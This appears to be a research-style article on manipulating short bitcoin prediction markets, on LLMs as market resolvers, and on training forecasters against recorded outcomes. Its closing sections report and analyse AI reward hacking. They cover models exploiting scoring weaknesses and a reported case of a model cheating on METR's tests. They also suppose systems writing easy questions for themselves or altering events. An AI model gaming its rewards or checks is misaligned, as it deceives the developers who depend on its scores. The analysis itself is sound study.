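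Dai and colleagues looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange by volume. They compared about 16,000 windows from the first eight weeks of the contract with windows from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket launched any of the bitcoin contracts they studied. For each ten-second interval, they measured net order flow, the difference between what traders bought and sold at the market price. Relative to earlier in the window, net order flow in the final ten seconds was 50% higher after the launch than before it.

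Order flow increased most in the windows where a push could matter most. In about 6% of windows, Polymarket traders still gave each side a 40–60% chance ten seconds before the end. The jump in order flow in those windows was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

Bitcoin's price also tended to move back afterward. On average, about a tenth of the price change in the final ten seconds disappeared in the next ten, or a quarter in the near-even windows. This reversal did not occur before the launch. If the late buyers had known something about bitcoin's value, the price should have stayed where they moved it. Most of the change lasted, though, so much of the late trading was probably ordinary.

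Dai and colleagues then labeled the tenth of windows with the most unusual late order flow as "manipulated". Net order flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million in these windows, compared with $68,000 in the rest. The labeled windows were more common at weekends and overnight, when it takes less money to move the price.

The table shows how often the underdog won when late traders pushed bitcoin's price in its favor, and how often it won in normal windows. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket began averaging prices over 60 seconds.

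| Favorite's chance shortly before the end | Pushed, Feb–Apr | Normal, Feb–Apr | Pushed, Aug–Oct | Normal, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

The bottom row shows why a push could be profitable. Suppose a trader buys 20,000 contracts on the underdog at 5 cents each, for $1,000. Raising the chance of winning from 1% to 34% raises the contracts' average value from $200 to $6,800. The push might require buying $1.7 million of bitcoin. If the trader then sells the bitcoin for 0.05% less, the loss is $850, so the plan makes $4,950 on average before fees.

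### Who gained, and did they mean to?

The study identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. These likely manipulators made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, who earn money by continually offering to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. CryptoNexa reports a net transfer from ordinary traders of $1.28 million, which doesn't match the study's breakdown.

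The $8.2 million estimate is also rough because of how Dai and colleagues selected accounts. They counted an account as a manipulator only if it took part in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them, so the group was certain to look profitable there. With so many traders, some would pass this test by luck and do no better than average outside those windows. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they selected accounts by profit and didn't observe anyone's intent. Binance's trades also aren't on a public blockchain, so no public record links a burst of bitcoin buying to the Polymarket account that gained from it.

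The late trading could be innocent hedging, but its timing and the odds make that seem unlikely. A market maker who has sold many "Up" contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying bitcoin. Such a trader should buy gradually as the risk builds up, but nearly all of the net buying came in the last 50 seconds. There is also little risk to offset when one side already has a 95% chance of winning, because small changes in bitcoin's price then hardly affect the contract's value. Pushes still reversed the expected outcome in about a third of the windows where traders were that confident.

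Polymarket's rule change is better evidence than the profits because it doesn't depend on which accounts the researchers picked. Polymarket started averaging on August 7, 2026, and used a 60-second average for the five-minute contracts from August 14. Dai and colleagues found that bursts above the original threshold fell from 10.3% of windows in the 11 weeks before the change to 6.2% in the 11 weeks from August 14. Pushes also stopped helping the underdog. If the bursts had been ordinary trading that happened to fall at five-minute marks, a new settlement rule on another platform shouldn't have reduced them.

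The researchers also followed 921 accounts that met their definition of a manipulator just before the change. These accounts had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but afterward they made only $8,000. Lucky traders would also have stopped winning, so the fall doesn't prove that all of them had been manipulating. But together with the change in order flow, the most likely explanation is that at least some of them had manipulated deliberately.

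### Averages and longer contracts

Averaging works because a brief push affects only part of the final number. Suppose bitcoin has to be 0.03% higher for "Up" to win. A trader who acts only in the last ten seconds of a 60-second average has to raise the price by 0.18%, six times as much. The trader could instead keep the price 0.03% higher for the whole minute while other people sell. Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators switched to this slower method.

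Averaging has a drawback, which is that it also reduces the effect of genuine late news. If bitcoin jumps five seconds before the end, the jump affects only a twelfth of the average. Someone who wanted protection against the price at a particular moment therefore gets something slightly different. This seems a small drawback for most bets on bitcoin.

Established exchanges use similar methods. CME's hourly event contracts settle on the average trade price over the final 30 seconds or minute, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's binary options on the Nasdaq-100 index use the exchange's closing auction, which combines many traders' orders into one price.

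A longer contract also helps, because the price has more time to move so far that a small push can't change the outcome. Polymarket's 15-minute contracts used the same single readings at first, but Dai and colleagues found a much weaker late burst in them between October 2025 and February 2026. The 15-minute contract was then the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short-term crypto contracts, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference. But the burst may have been weaker because traders had not yet discovered the trick.

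If bitcoin's price moves randomly, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. Tripling the window increases that distance by a factor of about 1.7, which makes a push of a given size about 40% less likely to change the outcome. Because there are also only a third as many settlements, the number per hour that such a push could change falls by about 80%. But the platform has to give up a popular product. Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute crypto contracts together traded over $4 billion within months of launch.

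If a market relies on a source such as a map or a news report, its rules can require the report to stay up for some time, which serves the same purpose as averaging. Suppose a market depends on whether, at midnight on Friday, a research institute's map shows a town as captured. An employee could color in the town at 11:50 p.m. and undo the change on Saturday morning. Under a rule that ignores later revisions, which is convenient for economic statistics, this false report would count. Requiring the map to show the same thing for 48 hours would give the institute time to notice, but it would delay payouts by two days.

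### More sources and smaller bets

Using several sources protects a question only if the sources are independent. Chainlink's bitcoin price combined many exchanges and took the middle of several estimates, but a large enough push to the price on Binance could move the combined price too. This is because traders constantly buy bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps the exchanges' prices close together. The Binance price was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's. Three newspapers that all repeat one reporter's story provide similarly little protection.

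Weather stations are more independent. If the freeze contract used the middle reading of three stations, someone would have to tamper with at least two thermometers to control the result. The farmer might object that only one of the three is near the orchard. Sources that publish words instead of numbers have no middle reading, so the criteria need to specify what happens when the sources disagree.

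Position limits reduce the reward for manipulation without making it harder. In the bitcoin example, the push raised the underdog's chance by 33 percentage points and cost $850. With a limit of 2,000 contracts, the push would bring in only $660 on average, so it wouldn't be worth doing. But one person can open several accounts, and Dai and colleagues had to treat each account as a separate trader because they couldn't see who owned it. Limits also restrict well-informed traders who can't affect the outcome, which can make prices less accurate.

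### Questions that one person can decide

None of these defenses does much when one person controls the answer and can change it without giving anything up. In October 2024, Polymarket ran a market on whom an HBO documentary would identify as Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous creator of bitcoin. Rahman and colleagues report that it drew $44 million in trading. The director said he hadn't taken part in the market and had advised his team not to. Other people tried to influence traders with fake evidence, including a professional-looking version of the film's closing credits. The fakes hardly moved the price and couldn't change the answer, but someone with control over the final cut might have changed it.

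A filmmaker who bets on an ending they have already chosen is trading on inside information. The market still resolves correctly, and the bet may make its price more accurate. But if the filmmaker changes the ending because of a bet, they are manipulating the outcome. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, so it makes sense to ban both by barring people who control an outcome from trading on it. Those people could still tip off a friend, and traders could still bribe or threaten them.

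A platform can avoid these problems by refusing such questions. US law requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats "corruption-prone event contracts" as a regulatory concern alongside insider trading and manipulation. But a complete ban would exclude some of the most useful questions, such as whether a president will veto a bill or a company will close a factory.

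A better test is to compare the money traders could win with what the decision-maker would lose by changing course. A president is unlikely to veto a bill for $10,000, but an executive giving a speech could add a particular word for that amount without losing anything.

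## Can language models act as resolvers?

Resolving questions takes a lot of work even when nobody tries to manipulate the outcome. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully. Each took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. At that pace, checking the 2.1 million answers proposed on Polymarket up to September 2026 would take about 460,000 hours.

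A language model that can search the web could do this work much more cheaply, and it has no financial stake in the outcome. In March 2025, UMA started a bot that reads Polymarket questions and posts a recommended answer on X, choosing from the same four options as UMA's voters. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, goes further and explores how models could help resolve markets in ways that are neutral and hard to manipulate.

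One of the firm's own examples would be difficult for any resolver. Traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders then disagreed about whether official information or credible reporting should decide the market. A model could apply either standard consistently, but if the rules don't specify which one takes precedence, the model, like a human resolver, has to choose between them.

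### 1,499 questions resolved by AI agents

Bosse and colleagues used AI agents both to write forecasting questions and to resolve them. Around the start of October 2025, the agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents then rated the drafts. The researchers kept only questions that got top marks for quality and clarity and that an AI agent would "very certainly" be able to resolve. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions.

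In January 2026, after the questions came due, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each one. Two of the agents had the same prompt, or set of instructions, and the third had a different one. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The agents' instructions were to read the criteria literally, list every search they made, and point out the weakest step in their own argument, so that a person could find mistakes quickly.

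The system recorded 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%). When two outvoted the third, Opus agreed with the majority 74% of the time. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

The expert's 100 questions were a random sample from this set, and the expert disagreed with the system on four of them. The system had recorded one Yes that should have been No and one No that should have been Yes, and it had answered two questions that it should have annulled. The expert thought three of the 100 should be annulled, and the system had annulled only one of those. All three lacked the data needed to resolve them. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped an agency from collecting it, and in the other two, the accepted sources didn't publish it.

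From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that their system gets 4.9% of answers wrong (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). But the 95% interval for the annulment rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes Metaculus' rate, so the sample doesn't establish that the AI-written questions are better. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions also thought 12 of them (8.1%) were too flawed to resolve properly.

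If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58. It annulled five, so it probably recorded a Yes or No for more than 50 questions that it should have closed without an answer. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro. Their prompt may also have contributed, because the published version asks for either "True" or "False", although it mentions annulment elsewhere.

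An accuracy of about 95% is good, but other agents had already selected the questions for being easy to resolve. About 71% of the system's answers were also No, so an agent that always answered No, without searching for anything, would have matched the system that often.

### Snippets, databases and events that didn't happen

Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on snippets from search results pages without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. It could also misuse the right source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 street-safety grants on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. Gemini checked the website in January, found a "last updated" date within the period, and resolved the question on that basis. But that date only shows when the page last changed, and the grants could have appeared earlier.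 Opus did better. Depending on the prompt, it either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine's web archive.

It can also be hard to establish that something didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, every major news site would have reported it, so a resolver who finds no reports can safely record No. Finding no reports is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the EU or Italy published a tender to extend the Blue-Raman undersea cable to East Africa.

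Suppose each of these events had a 20% chance of happening, and a search would find the famous one 95% of the time if it had happened, but the obscure one only 40% of the time. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of the famous event to about 1%, but that of the obscure event only to about 13%. A resolver that records No whenever a search finds nothing will therefore make many more mistakes on the obscure questions.

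Sometimes the answer is available online, but only in a database. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under two particular executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Most AI agents the researchers had used couldn't reliably fill in forms, use a website's search bar, or click to load more data. They also struggled to extract specific values from long PDFs.

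These problems don't usually matter because other pages tend to repeat the same facts. Newer agents may also be better at using websites. For now, someone who wants an AI system to resolve a question can help by naming a source that publishes its data on an ordinary web page and keeps dated copies.

### Matching UMA's voters

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* tested models on a harder set of 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed. Five models with web search answered each question three times, and the researchers compared each model's most common answer with UMA's.

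| Model | Markets matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 | 71.43% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, which the study treats as correct. In the 27 markets where DeepSeek disagreed, either the model or the voters could have been wrong. Independent reviewers could examine all 27 in about nine hours, at 20 minutes each. They would also need to check some of the markets where the two agreed, since both could have made the same mistake.

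Many of the 259 markets may have been easy by the time they resolved. UMA says more than 80% of disputes on its oracle are about timing, though only 54% of votes ended in "too early", so the exact share is uncertain. Once the event has happened, the answer to such a market is often obvious. Suppose 207 of the 259 markets, or 80%, were of this kind and DeepSeek got them all right. It would then need only 25 of the remaining 52 to reach its total of 232, which is no better than flipping a coin. The real split is unknown, but an overall rate of 89.58% is compatible with poor performance on markets like the one about Zelensky's suit.

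The models may also have seen UMA's decisions. The researchers told them in the prompt to use only information from before each decision, but this worked only if the models followed the instruction and could tell when the information on a page had appeared.

Even a search engine's date filter can let through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages from before each of 393 Metaculus questions opened. Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One search returned a 2016 article about North Korean missiles, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

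The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results include articles about conflict in the Middle East, which probably wouldn't have been so prominent before the Hamas attack on that date in 2023.

Leaks like these can make a forecaster look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 on 93 questions when given leak-free pages, and 0.11 when given pages with major leaks.

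A resolver, on the other hand, is supposed to know what happened, so most later information does no harm. But if a model reads a page that reports UMA's decision, such as a news story about the suit market, it can match the voters without judging the evidence. The study doesn't report how often this happened. Researchers could avoid the problem by recording each model's answer during the vote.

The same study also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules and timestamps alone. Half of the 1,098 test markets had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and identified only about a third of the disputed markets. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The rules therefore contain some information about future disputes, but not enough to be very useful.

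Models may still be able to recognize ambiguous wording, because disputes don't depend on wording alone. A clear market can be disputed if somebody proposes an answer a day early, and an ambiguous market can go undisputed if the ambiguous case never comes up. A better test would compare the gaps that models find in a set of rules with those that experienced question writers find.

### Three models, with people as a backup

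One way to reduce errors is to ask several different models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tests this on 1,189 Yes-or-No questions from 703 Kalshi markets. It uses DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. All three models received the same packet of up to ten web sources and had to answer Yes or No with a confidence from 0 to 1.

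| Method | Share matching Kalshi's answer |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Discussion followed by a vote | 76.1% |

If three models are each right 82% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was barely better than DeepSeek alone because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

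One such question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No because no source reported that the index had reached that level. In another case, the models had sources suggesting that a budget bill would cut Medicaid by about $825 billion, above the question's $800 billion threshold. They all answered No because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

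These questions also help explain why accuracy varied so much by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of crypto questions. Many crypto questions depend on a price at a particular time, which an ordinary price feed can supply but a general web search often can't. Chainlink, which sells oracle services, reports in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* that GPT-4o was right on 89.3% of 1,660 market outcomes. Kota points out that Chainlink tested only heavily traded markets, which probably had plenty of news coverage, and didn't exclude outcomes that the model might have memorized in training.

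In the discussion method, the models read one another's reasoning and could then change their answers. They changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Kota blames the method's poor results on confident models persuading others to adopt their mistakes, but a net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points. The models were already doing worse before the discussion. When all three agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in this experiment, compared with 88% in the one without discussion. The two experiments used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. The results suggest that discussion didn't help, but they don't show that it did much harm.

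Kota also proposes a rule for passing difficult cases to people. The system would record an answer automatically only if all three models agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, the median for the whole set. This rule would have resolved 563 questions (47%) automatically, with 97.9% accuracy, and left the other 626 to people. Disagreement is a useful warning, because when the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time.

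If people got all 626 right, about 12 errors would remain among the 1,189 answers, or 1%, a large improvement for about half the human work. However, Kota chose and tested the confidence threshold on the same questions, so the rule may do worse on new ones. Checking only split votes wouldn't be enough, because the models were unanimous in 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors. Kota suggests also letting the models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which could flag some of these cases for a person to check.

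### What wrong answers do to scores

Researchers often use a resolver's answers to compare forecasters, so they need to know how much its errors matter. Suppose a resolver records the opposite of the correct answer on 2% of questions, the rate of such errors in the expert's sample. A perfect forecaster, who always reports 0% or 100%, should have a Brier score of 0. But they would get the worst possible score of 1 on the 2% of questions resolved incorrectly, which would make their average 0.02.

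That is more than the 0.015 difference in Brier score between the two best models in Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149). The comparison is still meaningful with a 2% error rate as long as the errors are random, because they raise both models' scores by a similar amount.

If a forecast is a distance *e* from the correct answer, its penalty is *e*². With the opposite answer, the penalty is (1 − *e*)², which is higher by 1 − 2*e*. If the resolver flips a random fraction *f* of the answers, the forecaster's average score therefore rises by

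*f* × (1 − 2*m*),

where *m* is the forecaster's average distance from the correct answer. Suppose one model is off by 0.25 on average and another by 0.28. With 2% of the answers wrong, the first model's score rises by 0.0100 and the second's by 0.0088. A gap of 0.0150 shrinks to 0.0138, and the better model still wins. In any one set of questions, chance could move the gap a little further in either direction.

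The errors don't cancel out in the same way when researchers compare scores from two different question sets. A model that scores 0.134 on one set may be no better than a model that scores 0.144 on another, even if the questions are equally difficult, because the resolver for one set may have made more mistakes.

### When the resolver and the forecaster make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the resolver's errors are independent of the forecasts, which may not be true if the same model makes the forecasts and resolves them. Suppose a model is biased toward treating obscure bureaucratic events as not having happened. As a forecaster, it gives them low probabilities, and as a resolver, it records No when it can't find any reports. If such an event did happen, the wrong resolution makes the low forecast look accurate.

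Suppose this model gives an event a 10% chance and a rival gives it 40%. The event happens, so the penalties should be 0.81 for the model and 0.36 for the rival. If the model then resolves the question as No, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.16. This error turns the model's deficit of 0.45 into a lead of 0.15, a change of 0.60. In general, a wrong resolution changes the difference between two forecasters' penalties by twice the difference between their forecasts.

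In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, with Opus as a tiebreaker, and also ranked first as a forecaster. The researchers checked the ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples from their questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in all of them. But this check can't detect errors that Gemini 3 Pro made both as resolver and as forecaster, because each sample reuses the same recorded answers.

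The study gives some idea of how large the effect would have to be. Over 1,499 questions, an average gap of 0.015 adds up to about 22.5 penalty points. If 2% of the answers were wrong, that would be about 30 questions. To account for the whole gap, all 30 errors would have to favor Gemini 3 Pro, and its forecasts on those questions would have to differ from GPT-5's by about 38 percentage points on average. That seems unlikely, especially as one of the two wrong answers in the expert's sample should have been Yes and the other No.

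But two such errors in a sample of 100 are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an average difference of 11 percentage points would be enough if all the errors favored Gemini 3 Pro. Missed annulments could also affect the scores.

Other details make a large effect less likely. As a forecaster, Gemini 3 Pro used GPT-5's research instead of doing its own, so the two models based their forecasts on the same evidence. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might share some of its successor's habits, scored worse than both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Shared errors are still possible, but nothing in the results shows that they decided the ranking.

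El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study, where gpt-oss-120b both judged which pages contained leaks and made the forecasts. They recommend using different models as judges. This should help, but Kota's three models, each from a different developer, still made many of the same mistakes.

People can also check the answers where an error would matter most. In a comparison of two models, a wrong answer has a larger effect when their forecasts are further apart, so researchers could start with the 200 questions on which the models differed most. At 13 minutes each, this would take about 43 hours. Reviewers would need to check all 200, including those where every AI resolver agreed, and shouldn't see the forecasts until they had finished.

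## What would an AI learn from being graded on recorded outcomes?

A wrong recorded answer distorts comparisons between models graded against it. If developers use that answer for training, it also changes the model, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

### Training on resolved questions

The method is called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a formula turns the result into a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. In forecasting, an attempt is reasoning that ends in a probability.

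In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). An answer without a readable probability got −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because repeating them would have let it memorize the outcomes.

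A second run added 100,000 machine-written questions. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score was 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts, compared with 0.215 for the original model. OpenAI's o1, which is probably much larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model closed about 40% of the original model's gap to the market.

An earlier experiment suggests that models can learn from the outcomes themselves. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes models that wrote pairs of forecasts and then trained on which one was closer to the recorded answer. They became 7–10% more accurate than both the original models and copies trained on randomized answers. The copies had extra practice too, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain over them.

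*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) replaced market questions with 5,120 questions that an automated system wrote from news articles. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the model beat a related one seven times its size.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, instead trained an agent to search a dated news archive, forecast each event on several dates, and earn a reward for every forecast. After training on 1,028 Polymarket events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (This is the version for several answers, on which equal probabilities scored 0.771.)

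Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained an agent to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. They report that it scored 0.254 on only 265 questions, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both. The gain in calibration was more convincing, with the average error falling from 0.185 to 0.128. They hid market prices from the agents because models that could see them mostly moved toward the crowd's forecast.

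All of these models trained on events that had already happened, with later information filtered out. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that forecasts open questions and gets its reward once they resolve. This avoids most leaks, but developers have to wait for the answers.

### What the choice of questions teaches

A model can also learn from how researchers chose the questions. Suppose someone wrote a question in 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used it to test a model in 2025. Given the date and the fact that the test contains only resolved questions, the model can deduce that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another allow deductions like this.

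Questions written from news articles have a different problem, because news is mostly about things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this in advance, so a model can learn that oddly specific questions tend to resolve Yes. *Pitfalls* describes a small 2021 text classifier that was trained on such a dataset and given no news to read. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four possible answers, where guessing gets 25%, but only 55% on Yes-or-No questions from Metaculus, where guessing gets 50%.

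In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their text. A model trained with these leaks left in became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer instead of predicting it.

Even a sound set of questions has patterns that a model can learn without understanding any event. In Bosse and colleagues' set, only 29% of questions resolved Yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by their average excess improves its Brier score by the square of that excess, roughly 0.006 to 0.016. The upper figure is about as large as the gap between the study's two best models. This is a real improvement on similar questions, but it might not carry over to a set where more events happen.

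### Four premises

The concern about grading AI systems this way rests on a short argument:

1. The reward follows the recorded answer.
2. The recorded answer sometimes differs from what the question was meant to capture.
3. A stronger optimizer, meaning a person or AI system that searches for whatever earns the highest score, finds more of these differences.
4. A rising score can therefore come apart from the quality that developers want.

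The first premise is true of the reward formula, but a model may not learn exactly what the formula rewards. A common training method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which forecast the model learns to give.

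Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. The Brier penalties for these forecasts are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the cases where the event happens four times as much relative weight. This turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, so training pushes the forecasts toward 94%.

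Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in their 2025 experiments. With the standard method, 39% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. The model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

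### Random and predictable errors

The second premise is also true, but how much it matters depends on the kind of error. *Pitfalls* cites an error rate of 1–5% for one automatically resolved dataset, similar to the rate in Bosse and colleagues' study. If a resolver flips a random 2% of answers, the best forecast for a 99% event drops only slightly, to about 97%.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. *Pitfalls* proves that when the recorded answers contain random errors, forecasters can improve this score by keeping their probabilities within certain limits. If 2% of answers are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best limits are about 4% and 96%. But these limits reduce the average penalty, which is about 0.52, by less than 0.001.

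Predictable errors in resolution matter more than unpredictable ones. If an obscure event has a 20% chance of happening and the resolver finds only 40% of such events, the chance of a recorded Yes is 8%. A model trained on many such questions will learn to forecast 8%, which improves its score but makes its forecasts of the actual event worse.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's errors add only noise, because the resolver is a fixed model that never sees the forecasts. This separation stops the forecaster from influencing the resolver, but the forecaster could still learn the resolver's tendencies from thousands of recorded answers.

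### Searching for a high score

To see how search can make matters worse, imagine that a developer asks an AI system for plans to shorten a hospital's waiting times. The developer keeps the plan with the best predicted effect on the average recorded wait. Suppose 2% of the system's plans get full marks through a loophole, such as starting the clock later. If the plans are independent, the chance that a set of *n* plans includes at least one of these is

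1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This is 18% for 10 plans and 87% for 100.

Suppose also that the honest plans score evenly between 0 and 0.9, that these scores match their real quality, and that the loophole plans do nothing for patients. The winning plan then has these averages:

| Plans compared | Chance the winner uses the loophole | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
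| 10 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Some search helps, because comparing ten plans finds a better honest one. With more plans, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. The numbers depend on the loophole beating every honest plan. If some honest plans could also get full marks, they would sometimes win. A more capable system might think of better honest plans, but it might also notice the loophole more often. If it used the loophole in 10% of its plans, there would be a 65% chance that at least one plan in a set of only ten used it.

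Training can have the same effect as choosing the best plan. In Afifi and colleagues' training run, the agents made about 16,900 attempts at the questions. If a loophole appeared in 2% of those attempts, training would reinforce it about 340 times. The agents had much less room to exploit loopholes than the hospital planner did, because they submitted only a probability for scoring.

Picking the top model from a ranking is also a search. *Pitfalls* gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether a series of other coins will all land heads two-thirds of the time or all land tails two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who knows only this should say 50% each time, for an average log score of −0.69 (higher is better). One who always says 67% heads averages −0.64 if the coins favor heads and −0.87 if they favor tails. Betting on one side is worse on average, but in a long contest,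 a forecaster who bet on the correct side will almost certainly beat the honest one. Similarly, a model that assumes one candidate will win an election may come top on a set of political questions. The more models researchers compare, the more likely it is that one of them made the right bet.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Some evidence suggests that models can score well without doing what their developers wanted. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to give an answer and a confidence q, and its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

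If a model honestly reports a confidence of q, its expected reward is q². Naming someone with a 10% chance earns only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for each correct answer, which raised the expected reward for a 10% guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

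This was a weakness in the reward rather than an error in the record, since the model lost very little reward by not guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests is a clearer case of exploitation, but those tasks weren't forecasts, so the cheating doesn't show how often a forecasting model would cheat. Together, the two cases still support the fourth premise as a claim about what can happen.

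### What the system is able to do

A system that only forecasts has few ways to exploit recorded outcomes. It can learn to predict the resolver's decision rather than the event, but the two are almost the same when the criteria are clear and the evidence is easy to find.

A system that writes the questions it is graded on can make them easy. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. The system could write hundreds of these, forecast close to 0%, and get an excellent score even if every question was resolved correctly. It could also write questions that can never resolve No.

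A system that proposes both a plan and the criteria for its success has even more freedom. The criteria will have gaps, as any contract does, and the system that earns the reward also decides where those gaps are. If the system can act on the world, it may also be able to change the event or the source's report of it.

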